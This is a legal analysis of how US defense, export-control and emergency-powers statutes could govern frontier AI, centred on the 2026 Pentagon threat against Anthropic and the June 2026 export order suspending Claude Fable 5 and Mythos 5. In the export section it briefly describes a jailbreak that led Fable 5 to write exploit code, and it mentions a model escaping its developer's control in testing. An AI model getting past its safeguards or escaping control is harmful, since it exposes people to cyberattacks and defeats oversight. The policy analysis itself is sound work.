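Mehra makes a fuller argument against the order. The president can collect information only to enforce or administer the act, and Mehra reads the act as a way to secure goods and services needed for national defense. Presidents have traditionally used it for shortages or specific crises, whereas AI was a booming industry with more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the order. Mehra also argues that the order's concerns about discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs had little to do with defense, and that the reports seemed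 designed to inform future regulation. Compliance might also cost enough to trigger the major questions doctrine.

Some of these points are weaker than others. The language about discrimination and jobs comes from the order's general statements of purpose. Section 4.2, which required the reports, mentions neither and covers biological weapons, software flaws and the security of model weights. The lack of a shortage is not decisive, since a study of what industry can supply may well find that supply is ample. A duty to file reports probably does not raise a major question, as the example of a reporting rule in the previous section suggests.

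Mehra's point about purpose is harder to answer. The Commerce Department's first justification fits the act well, because the government could use Title III money to encourage more suitable models if the reports showed that too few were on the way. But the department also wanted to ensure that developers had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse, and the act gives it no clear power to require safeguards. A judge who read the statute strictly might allow questions about capacity and planned training runs but reject some of the questions about dangerous capabilities. The department also called the program an "ongoing assessment," which would make it harder to defend as a "study."

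Mehra accepts that a narrower order could be lawful. It would need to have a concrete link to defense capabilities, respond to a specific threat, and use measures that serve tangible defense needs. For example, Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to a president who required developers to disclose security vulnerabilities because of threats from foreign adversaries. Mehra also suggests that a president could require developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter hostile uses of AI. This requirement would go further than the 2023 order, which only required reports, and it is hard to see which title of the act would authorize it.

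In May 2026, the Trump administration was weighing a more demanding proposal, a review system that would give the government early access to frontier models. Ball and Frazier (2026) considered this proposal in *Kicking the Tires*. They went through the act title by title, concluded that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly" anywhere in it, and recommended voluntary testing instead. Their article is not fully independent of Mehra's, since it cites Mehra and Ball is also affiliated with the Mercatus Center. But their conclusion would hold even on a broad reading of "national defense," because vetting requires the developer to hand over the model or let officials run it, whereas a report only describes the model.

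The government's best reply would be that section 705 allows inspections of "property," that a model is property, and that testing it is a form of inspection. No court appears to have considered this argument, and the inspection would still have to serve the administration of the act. Even if the argument succeeded, the developer could release the model during the inspection.

### Whether a priority order could require safety work

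Title I is more forceful than section 705 because it lets the government require a company to act as well as report. But it works through contracts, so the government has to be buying something. An agency might place a priority order for a version of a model with stronger security, or for a set of safety tests. The developer would have to do that work first, but could keep selling its ordinary model to everyone else. Some uses of Title I also require the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to the national defense.

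*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes two more ambitious possibilities. The government could allocate AI chips only to developers that met its licensing requirements, or it could order developers that didn't meet them to prioritize other work over potentially dangerous models. Either would be a partial licensing system, and the paper calls such an aggressive use of Title I unlikely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used priority orders to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to prevent companies from making products. A court would probably treat a licensing system based on the word "allocate" as the kind of newly discovered power that the major questions doctrine disfavors.

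In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove safety restrictions on Anthropic's AI. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its AI. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth said the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the act to force it to tailor its model to the military's needs.

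Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported the threat, both citing unnamed sources. The threat is therefore well attested, but the accounts differ about what it involved. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would use the software whether or not the company agreed, but did not mention changing it.

That difference could decide a lawsuit. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the day after the meeting, says that the legal answer depends on what the government demands and that the act's ambiguities "cut both ways." An order for a model that Anthropic already sells would resemble an ordinary priority contract, though the two sides would still disagree about its terms. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because the company would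 have to create a product it does not offer. The Pentagon chose the supply-chain designation instead, so the question remains open. If the government can dictate contract terms under Title I, it can remove a developer's safety restrictions as easily as add new ones.

### When the powers expire

Under a sunset clause, most of the act expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), though the recent renewals have been short.

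| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Most of the act expired | None |
| November 2025 | A funding law revived it | January 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 | The annual defense policy law extended it | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2, 2026 | President Trump signed a stopgap funding law | December 11, 2026 |

The latest extension of the Defense Production Act is a single sentence in the September stopgap funding bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House passed the bill by 370 votes to 48 (Edwards, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*, 2026), and the president signed it (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). Congress had not passed another stopgap by November 30 (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The White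 House had suggested funding the government through March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. The September law needed a separate provision to extend the act, so a new stopgap would presumably need one too.

Ramish and colleagues explain that during the Act's 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, but companies had to keep performing existing ones. A lapse would also disrupt a rule requiring quarterly AI reports, because a developer could argue that it had no duty to file if a deadline fell during the gap. The government could still prosecute violations from before the lapse.

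Section 705 may not expire with the rest of the act. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* section lists the parts of Title VII that do not expire, and section 705 is not among them. But section 705 gives the president its power while the act is in effect and for "two years thereafter." The government could argue that those words would be pointless if the power ended with the act. A developer would reply that Congress rewrote the termination clause in 2009 and left section 705 off the list of exceptions. The developer's reading is probably simpler, so an agency should not rely on the extra two years.

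Section 708, the power to approve voluntary agreements, does not expire. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. Officials can then bring companies together to negotiate an agreement. The attorney general and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, or their delegates, attend the meetings. The agreement takes effect only if the attorney general finds that a less anticompetitive approach could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement lasts five years unless officials renew it, and companies that follow it have a defense against antitrust lawsuits.

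This could be useful for safety, because competitors who agree to slow down might otherwise break antitrust law. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that developers could use section 708 to share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, or agree to pause increases in the size of training runs. But the government cannot force a company to join such an agreement.

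### The House reform bill

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the act's temporary powers to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on April 15, 2026. As of August 13, the Congressional Research Service reported no companion bill in the Senate. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

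The bill would only modestly change the president's power to obtain information. The maximum fine for refusing to answer would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, and the president could not use the power to obtain sensitive personal information. A new subcommittee on emerging technology would study AI, among other fields, and its effects on activities essential to national defense. The bill would not create a duty to report on frontier models or settle whether section 705 already supports one.

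Title I would become narrower, letting the president use priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A repeat of the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic would need one of these declarations, which would give developers some protection. It might not be much, since a president could rely on one of the many emergencies already in force. The 2023 AI order cited an emergency over cyberattacks that was declared in 2015.

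The bill would also expand the definition of national defense to include preparing for and responding to public health emergencies. That change could help an agency justify asking whether a model can assist in making biological weapons.

### How the act measures up against the five duties

1. Reporting on training and test results is what the act supports best. A survey limited to questions about defense would probably survive a lawsuit. Permanent quarterly reporting is more doubtful, and either would depend on Congress keeping section 705 alive.

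2. The act could support some incident reporting, although the 2023 order did not specifically require it. The Commerce Department could ask developers in a periodic survey whether anyone had stolen their model weights, since this affects whether the military can rely on a model. A duty to report each incident within a few days would be harder to justify as a study of industry.

3. Section 705 lets the government ask how a developer protects its model, but not require better protection. A priority contract could include security terms for the model the government was buying.

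4. The act does not clearly authorize mandatory outside testing before release. The argument that testing is an inspection of property is possible but untested.

5. The government could not use section 705 to delay or stop a release. Using Title I for this purpose would be unprecedented and would probably fail in court. Developers could agree to a delay under section 708, but officials could not order one.

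## Export control law and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

The Defense Production Act gives the government no clear power to stop the release of an AI model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department came close to stopping one under export control law. It sent Anthropic a letter about foreign users, and within hours the company switched off its two most capable models for everyone, including Americans.

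The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers civilian products that also have military uses. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) defines exports to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is known as a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is not a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of a protected group such as refugees. The department can require a license for an export, attach conditions to the license, and notify companies individually that they need one. Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, this statute has no expiry date.

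### From the launch to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and Mythos 5 had fewer. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

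An is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

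The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions. His second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, waived the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also noted a commitment from Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," but did not explain what that meant. Fable 5 remained restricted.

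On June 30, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The company reported that the classifier blocked the technique behind the dispute more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards.

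Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test them before broad release. It would share information about serious misuse and set aside computing power for government research.

### Two accounts of the risk

The dispute began with a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one.

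*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail in a way that made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said the administration issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

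Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws were simple and already known. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

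Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside reporting supports it. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* describes the capabilities in the Amazon report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. The same article suggests that the report had convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing the model's more dangerous abilities were imminent. If so, it did not matter much that weaker models could match the capabilities in the report.

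Anthropic had said that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a model. In its statement, the company still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked about a reported warning from Amazon's chief executive, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026).

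### The authorities cited in the letter

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the June 12 letter. For both, what the law covers does not match what the Commerce Department ordered.

Part of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), requires the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The statute allows interim controls and gives the example of informing a person that an export needs a license, which describes the Anthropic letter well.

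But the power applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)," which sets out a process for identifying it. Several agencies must take part and consider how controls would affect American development of the technology, and the process must "include a notice and comment period." Anthropic received its letter three days after the launch, which left no time for public comment on these models. The department could argue that an earlier process had identified some broader category of AI, or that it can impose an interim control before completing the process, though the second argument is hard to reconcile with the word "identified."

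Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised this problem in a June 18 letter, published as the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. Kessler told the July hearing that is-informed letters do not need the interagency review that license applications get. That may be true of such letters in general, since another provision of the act lets the department notify companies individually. But section 4817 has its own process, and Kessler's statement does not show that the department could skip it.

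The letter also cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The regulation lets the bureau require a license for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. It names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The bureau reviews license applications under this rule with a presumption of refusal.

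Canada, Japan and Britain are not on the list, yet the order covered their citizens. The government's best reply is that the regulation covers diversion as well as direct use. A Russian intelligence officer could open an account from another country, and Anthropic could not have told the officer from an ordinary customer. That risk might justify strict identity checks, or a ban in places where diversion is likely. It is a weaker reason to require a license for a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic already employs. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

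### Does a foreign user receive an export?

Both authorities apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. If an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a bug, a server in the United States runs the model and sends back text. Whether this is an export depends on whether the government is trying to control the weights, the text or access to the running model.

Export law fits model weights best. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself." The June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also says that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. But a control on weights would not affect the Toronto engineer, because the weights never leave the server. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company might need to fix the problem that worried the government. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion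 Rule briefly imposed export controls on weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

The text that the model sends back does cross the border. Under the act, technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item." Rozenshtein points out that this arguably covers some model outputs, such as instructions that help someone carry out a cyberattack, if the regulations already control the tools for such attacks. Such an answer would clearly be a release to the person who reads it.

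This argument supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. Most answers, such as a recipe or a summary of a contract, contain no controlled technology. A rule about outputs would also have to identify the controlled items that the information helps someone make or use. Lutnick's letter named the two models without limiting the order to answers containing controlled technology or identifying those items. To justify a ban on every foreign user, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The two sides disputed whether the filters could do so.

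The department's remaining argument has to be that letting a foreigner use the model is itself an export, regardless of what the model outputs. Its past guidance weighs against this. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if it involved no transfer of technology or source code. All three were still on the bureau's website in June. The Harvard essay adds that, in a 2016 rule, the bureau said "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

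The regulations are no more helpful. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release* (2016) provision, technology or source code is released only when a foreign person inspects something that "reveals" it or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. A person who chats with Fable 5 sees its answers, but not its weights, code or design.

The department's strongest argument for treating access as a release is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic has often complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models, so it would be awkward for the company to deny the risk.

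The Harvard essay replies with an analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, slowly and with difficulty, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. It argues that if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model one.

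The analogy to object code is persuasive for foreign nationals inside the United States, because the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016) excludes object code from deemed exports, which are releases to foreign nationals within the country. The analogy is less useful for users abroad, such as an engineer in Toronto, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. A better argument for those users is that the model itself is not sent to them. Distillation, which means training another model on the answers, takes a great many questions, so it is a reason to limit bulk use rather than to bar someone who asks three questions a day.

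Rozenshtein's view that the order had a "plausible" legal framework is compatible with many of these doubts. He was contrasting the order with the Pentagon's earlier designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and he thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. He also wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter showed that the order targeted the models themselves, which made it harder to defend as a control on dangerous outputs.

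The department might have a stronger case if it first added remote access to the transfers listed in its regulations. Under the act, "export" *includes* certain transfers, which leaves some room for others, whereas under the regulation it *means* the transfers listed. The department could then argue that the statute allows the addition. A court would still have to agree, but the department would no longer be contradicting its own rules.

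### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to settle this question. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let the bureau regulate foreign access to controlled American technology over a network. Rozenshtein explains that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software.

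The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that the bureau needs new authority, whereas the June letter was premised on the bureau already having it. A court might agree with Mayer Brown, since judges applying the major questions doctrine have counted unsuccessful bills against an agency. But the inference is not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and a House vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

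Even if the bill became law, the department would still have to show that the model was an item under its control. If it relied on the military-intelligence rule again, it would also have to explain why the risk extended to users everywhere.

### Why the order was hard to challenge

Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's work under the statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the notice and comment requirements and the chapter on judicial review.

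Lutnick gave no reasons for the June order, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. A developer could ordinarily argue that an unexplained order against one company was arbitrary, but that claim is probably unavailable here.

A challenger can still claim that the order violated the Constitution or that the department exceeded its power under the statute. Courts have long heard such claims without the Administrative Procedure Act, but they often require a clear violation, so the government may win if it has a plausible legal basis. *Loper Bright*, which told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, may also be less helpful here because the Supreme Court based it on a section of the Act that does not apply to export controls. A challenger would reply that judges must interpret statutes even when the Act does not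 apply. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025), a student note in a Berkeley law journal, argues that courts will generally uphold export decisions. However, the note predates the Anthropic order and recommends that any controls on AI be narrow.

The penalties are another deterrent. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach the greater of $300,000 or twice the transaction's value per violation. Anthropic had said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so ignoring the order while a court considered it would have been reckless. The company negotiated instead.

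Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, is an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows.

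Legion also argued that the model's outputs are "informational materials," which the law on emergency economic powers protects from government control. Section 4813(b) of the Export Control Reform Act incorporates this protection by barring the department from controlling items that the emergency powers law exempts, although the Harvard essay describes the protection as missing from the export regulations. Whether an AI model or its outputs are informational materials is unsettled.

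The department withdrew its order a week after Legion sued, so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* lost most of its practical purpose. No ruling on the order's legality appears to have followed. Legion could argue that the case still matters because the department might send another letter. Judges are sometimes receptive to that argument when the government stops a challenged practice but keeps the power to resume it.

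### Can an export power govern releases at home?

The order did not bar Americans from using either model. They lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. A developer that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans under the same order, though losing its foreign customers and the work of some of its own researchers would still have been a severe penalty.

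Congress also told the department to restrict exports only as far as necessary to keep them from significantly strengthening another country's military against American interests, or to advance U.S. foreign policy. One purpose listed in the act is to prevent the disruption of critical infrastructure, which fits a concern about foreign hackers. But the act does not address an American who uses a model to attack a local hospital, or a model that escapes its developer's control during testing.

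If the department openly used export licenses to decide which models Americans could have, it would also weaken its position under the major questions doctrine. The Export Control Reform Act expressly provides for licenses, which gives the department a stronger position than a statute that only lets an agency "regulate," and several justices would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs. Both points help the department only as long as the rule is really about exports.

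Export law is more useful as leverage. The department can attach conditions to a license, and a developer facing a worldwide ban has good reason to accept them, or to offer commitments before officials demand them. Anthropic's promises of June 30 are an example. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary testing program in the president's June 2 order. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." OpenAI had already limited its first release of GPT-5.6, on June 26, to partners whose names it shared with the government.

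This kind of leverage is unpredictable because it depends on private letters to individual companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often used is-informed letters for dealings with particular buyers, sometimes as a first step toward a public rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could take such a step here by defining the technical features that make a model dangerous and publishing a temporary control on every model that has them. That would treat developers equally and let them know in advance what to expect, but it would not resolve the dispute over remote access.

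Export law also has a gap for models whose developers publish the weights, so it may be weakest for the releases that are hardest to reverse. The regulations exempt software that is widely available to the public. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption for Fable 5, though the company had offered access to the model without releasing its weights. A developer that posted its weights online would have a stronger claim to the exemption. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication.

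### What export law offers for each of the five duties

| Duty | What the department could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report on training and test results | Demand information it needs to run export controls, including test results in a license application | The information must serve export controls, so a general reporting program would be doubtful |
| Report incidents | Make prompt reports of jailbreaks or stolen weights a condition of a license | The duty would cover only developers that need a license |
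| Secure the model | Control the weights as technology, and require safeguards against unlicensed transfers to foreign persons | The department would first have to put the weights under control, and the act does not address theft by Americans |
| Submit to outside testing before release | Refuse a license until CAISI or another body has tested the model | A developer could release the model to Americans alone without a license |
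| Delay or stop release when ordered | Block foreign access immediately by letter, which in June 2026 stopped all access for more than two weeks | The legal basis for controlling remote access is doubtful, and the act gives no power over purely domestic use |

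## Emergency economic powers and the plan to identify foreign cloud customers

In June 2026, the Commerce Department had to treat a foreigner's use of an American AI model as an export, which stretched the export rules. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) avoids part of that problem because it covers transactions, including services. As the Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order notes, American sanctions on Russia already restrict some "cloud-based services." But IEEPA's own limits make it far more useful against foreign customers and suppliers than against an American developer.

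### What the president must show

The president can use IEEPA's powers only after declaring a national emergency over a threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States." The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

The president can then "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions to deal with the threat, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in them. The government can intervene when a cloud company in Seattle rents servers to a firm in Moscow, but generally not when it rents them to a firm in Ohio and no foreigner has a stake in the deal. The government can place the legal duty on the American party to a foreign deal, and the act expressly lets the president require records and reports about such transactions.

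Presidents often declare these emergencies. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the 2024 LawAI survey, cites a count in which IEEPA was the only or main statute behind 65 of 71 emergencies declared since 1976. In August 2023, President Biden used IEEPA to restrict American investment in AI and other sensitive technologies in "countries of concern." The main attempt to use IEEPA to track AI model training is a proposed rule for cloud companies.

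### The orders behind the cloud rule

Cloud companies rent processors and storage to customers, who use them to run their own software. A hacker abroad can rent an American server, attack from it, and move to another before investigators find out who was paying.

President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015, in Executive Order 13694. On January 19, 2021, President Trump built on it with Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and allowed the department to restrict customers involved in attacks. The 2023 AI order, Executive Order 14110, added reporting on foreign customers who train large AI models and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services. President Biden cited IEEPA and the 2015 emergency as his authority in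 the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023).

The AI reports were also meant to support chip controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company might rent the same chips over the internet. The LawAI survey explains that tracking foreign training runs would make this workaround harder.

### What a cloud provider would have had to do

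The Department of Commerce published the proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on January 29, 2024. A company in Singapore might, for example, want to rent American servers for three months to train a large model.

The provider would first have collected the company's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would have needed this information from American customers too, but would only have had to verify the identities of foreign ones. It would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the Singapore company or had substantial control over it. Providers could have designed their own checks, but would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify each year that their procedures were up to date.

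Within 15 days of the deal, the provider would have sent the department a report on the training run. Besides identifying the customer, the report would have covered:

- the estimated number of computing operations
- the expected start and end dates
- training practices, including the type of AI chip
- policies for protecting the model's weights
- any security breach in the previous four years that had exposed model weights or source code.

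The duty to report would also have applied if a provider had reason to know about the training, so a provider could not have avoided it by asking no questions. A deal could have become reportable after it began, for example if the model turned out to be more capable than the provider expected. The rule would also have covered an American company that invested in a foreign developer by giving it cloud credits, if the investor had reason to believe the developer would use them to train such a model.

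The proposal covered models that could aid or automate cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws or tricking people into revealing passwords, without specifying how large a model had to be. The department planned to set the technical conditions later through "interpretive rules," which agencies can normally issue without public comment. But it also called its determinations binding, so a provider could have argued that a threshold set this way required notice and comment. The exemption for foreign affairs might have protected the department.

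The department could also have banned or restricted accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious use, or for customers in a country where such use was common. It would first have had to investigate, consult other departments and consider the cost to American providers. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, whereas Anthropic had to act on its export letter immediately. Training a powerful model would not have justified a ban without evidence of malicious activity.

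### The likely costs and benefits

The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 American companies. The range is wide because the department did not know how many telecommunications resellers also sold cloud services. It expected a company to spend about 80 hours designing its identity checks and $39 on each new account.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the rule's aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but argued that the rule would be ineffective, would put customers' privacy at risk and would make American cloud companies less competitive. Some respondents to the department's 2021 request for early comments had similarly warned that skilled hackers would evade identity checks and that foreign customers might switch to foreign providers.

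Evasion is a serious problem for the rule's original purpose, since a hacker may need only one cheap server and a stolen credit card. It is less serious for AI training. Training a very large model takes thousands of chips for weeks, at great expense, so the provider will probably already know a good deal about the customer. The customer could still hide behind a shell company, so the checks on owners matter.

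### Where the rule stands now

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which was based on a copy from March 2025.

The two halves of the proposal now have different legal support. President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, which ended the instruction to require AI training reports and checks by foreign resellers. His 2021 order on identity checks remains in effect. He renewed the cyber emergency in March 2026, and his notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the 2021 order among the steps taken to address it. The department could therefore still finish the identity-check half of the proposal, but it would probably need a new presidential order to bring back the AI reports.

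The administration has since turned to export law to deal with remote access to chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on November 19. Companies now need a license to supply advanced AI chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said when it announced the rule that it wanted to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The new rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, while the 2024 proposal would have covered any foreign customer of an American provider and given the government information about what the customer was training.

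### Executive Order 13873 and technology from abroad

In May 2019, President Trump declared another emergency under IEEPA, this one over foreign technology inside the United States. His Executive Order 13873 addressed the danger that foreign adversaries would exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. It lets the Commerce Department block or set conditions on risky transactions in technology from companies under an adversary's control or jurisdiction.

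This power is well suited to imports. If a Chinese developer offered a chatbot to American hospitals, the department could examine the risk and forbid the sale, or perhaps require security tests before allowing it. The LawAI survey suggests using IEEPA similarly, to require foreign companies to take certain safety measures before selling an AI model in the United States.

The 2019 order is a poor fit for an American company's release of its own model. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the order an even weaker basis for the restrictions on Anthropic's models than the export theory. The government could say that foreign adversaries would use the models to attack American networks, which resembles the emergency the order describes. But the order deals with technology from suppliers tied to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic is not one of them.

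### The Berman Amendment

The Berman Amendment to IEEPA, which Congress enacted in 1988 and broadened in 1994, bars the president from using the act to restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials." It applies regardless of format and lists publications, films, photographs and compact disks among its examples.

In 2020, the first Trump administration tried to use IEEPA and the 2019 technology emergency to remove TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, from American app stores. Federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because they found that the restrictions probably violated the amendment's protection for informational materials.

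A chatbot's answer is usually text, so it seems clearly protected, as Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit over the June order. But the Treasury Department's sanctions rules protect only materials that already exist, and a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks. The government could argue that it was restricting a made-to-order service, like a commissioned report. A developer would reply that the amendment contains no such limit, and that since *Loper Bright* a judge does not have to accept Treasury's reading.

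Model weights exist before anyone buys them, so they avoid the timing problem, but they may not be "information" in the sense Congress meant. The LawAI survey calls the law uncertain on this point. Its discussion of free speech notes that weights are instructions to a computer and that people cannot read them. The government could make the same argument under the Berman Amendment. The argument isn't conclusive, because nobody can read a compact disk without a machine either. But the disk contains a particular song or text, while weights give a computer the ability to produce new ones. A judge might be more willing to protect weights that a developer had published for everyone than weights it was selling privately to one foreign buyer.

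Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 export rule formally deleted the control category for model weights, so an administration that wanted to restrict them might turn to IEEPA instead.

The Berman Amendment is much less of a problem for the cloud rule, because renting out processors is not exporting information, and a duty to identify customers does not stop anyone from publishing or reading anything.

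### Can an American model be a foreign threat?

IEEPA requires only that a "substantial part" of the threat come from abroad. The Center for American Progress' *The White House*, a chapter of the 2024 survey by Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues, suggests that a dangerous model from an American developer might meet this requirement if it depends on foreign-made chips for training and operation. The president could then investigate or prohibit transactions related to the model, even if the developer released it only in the United States.

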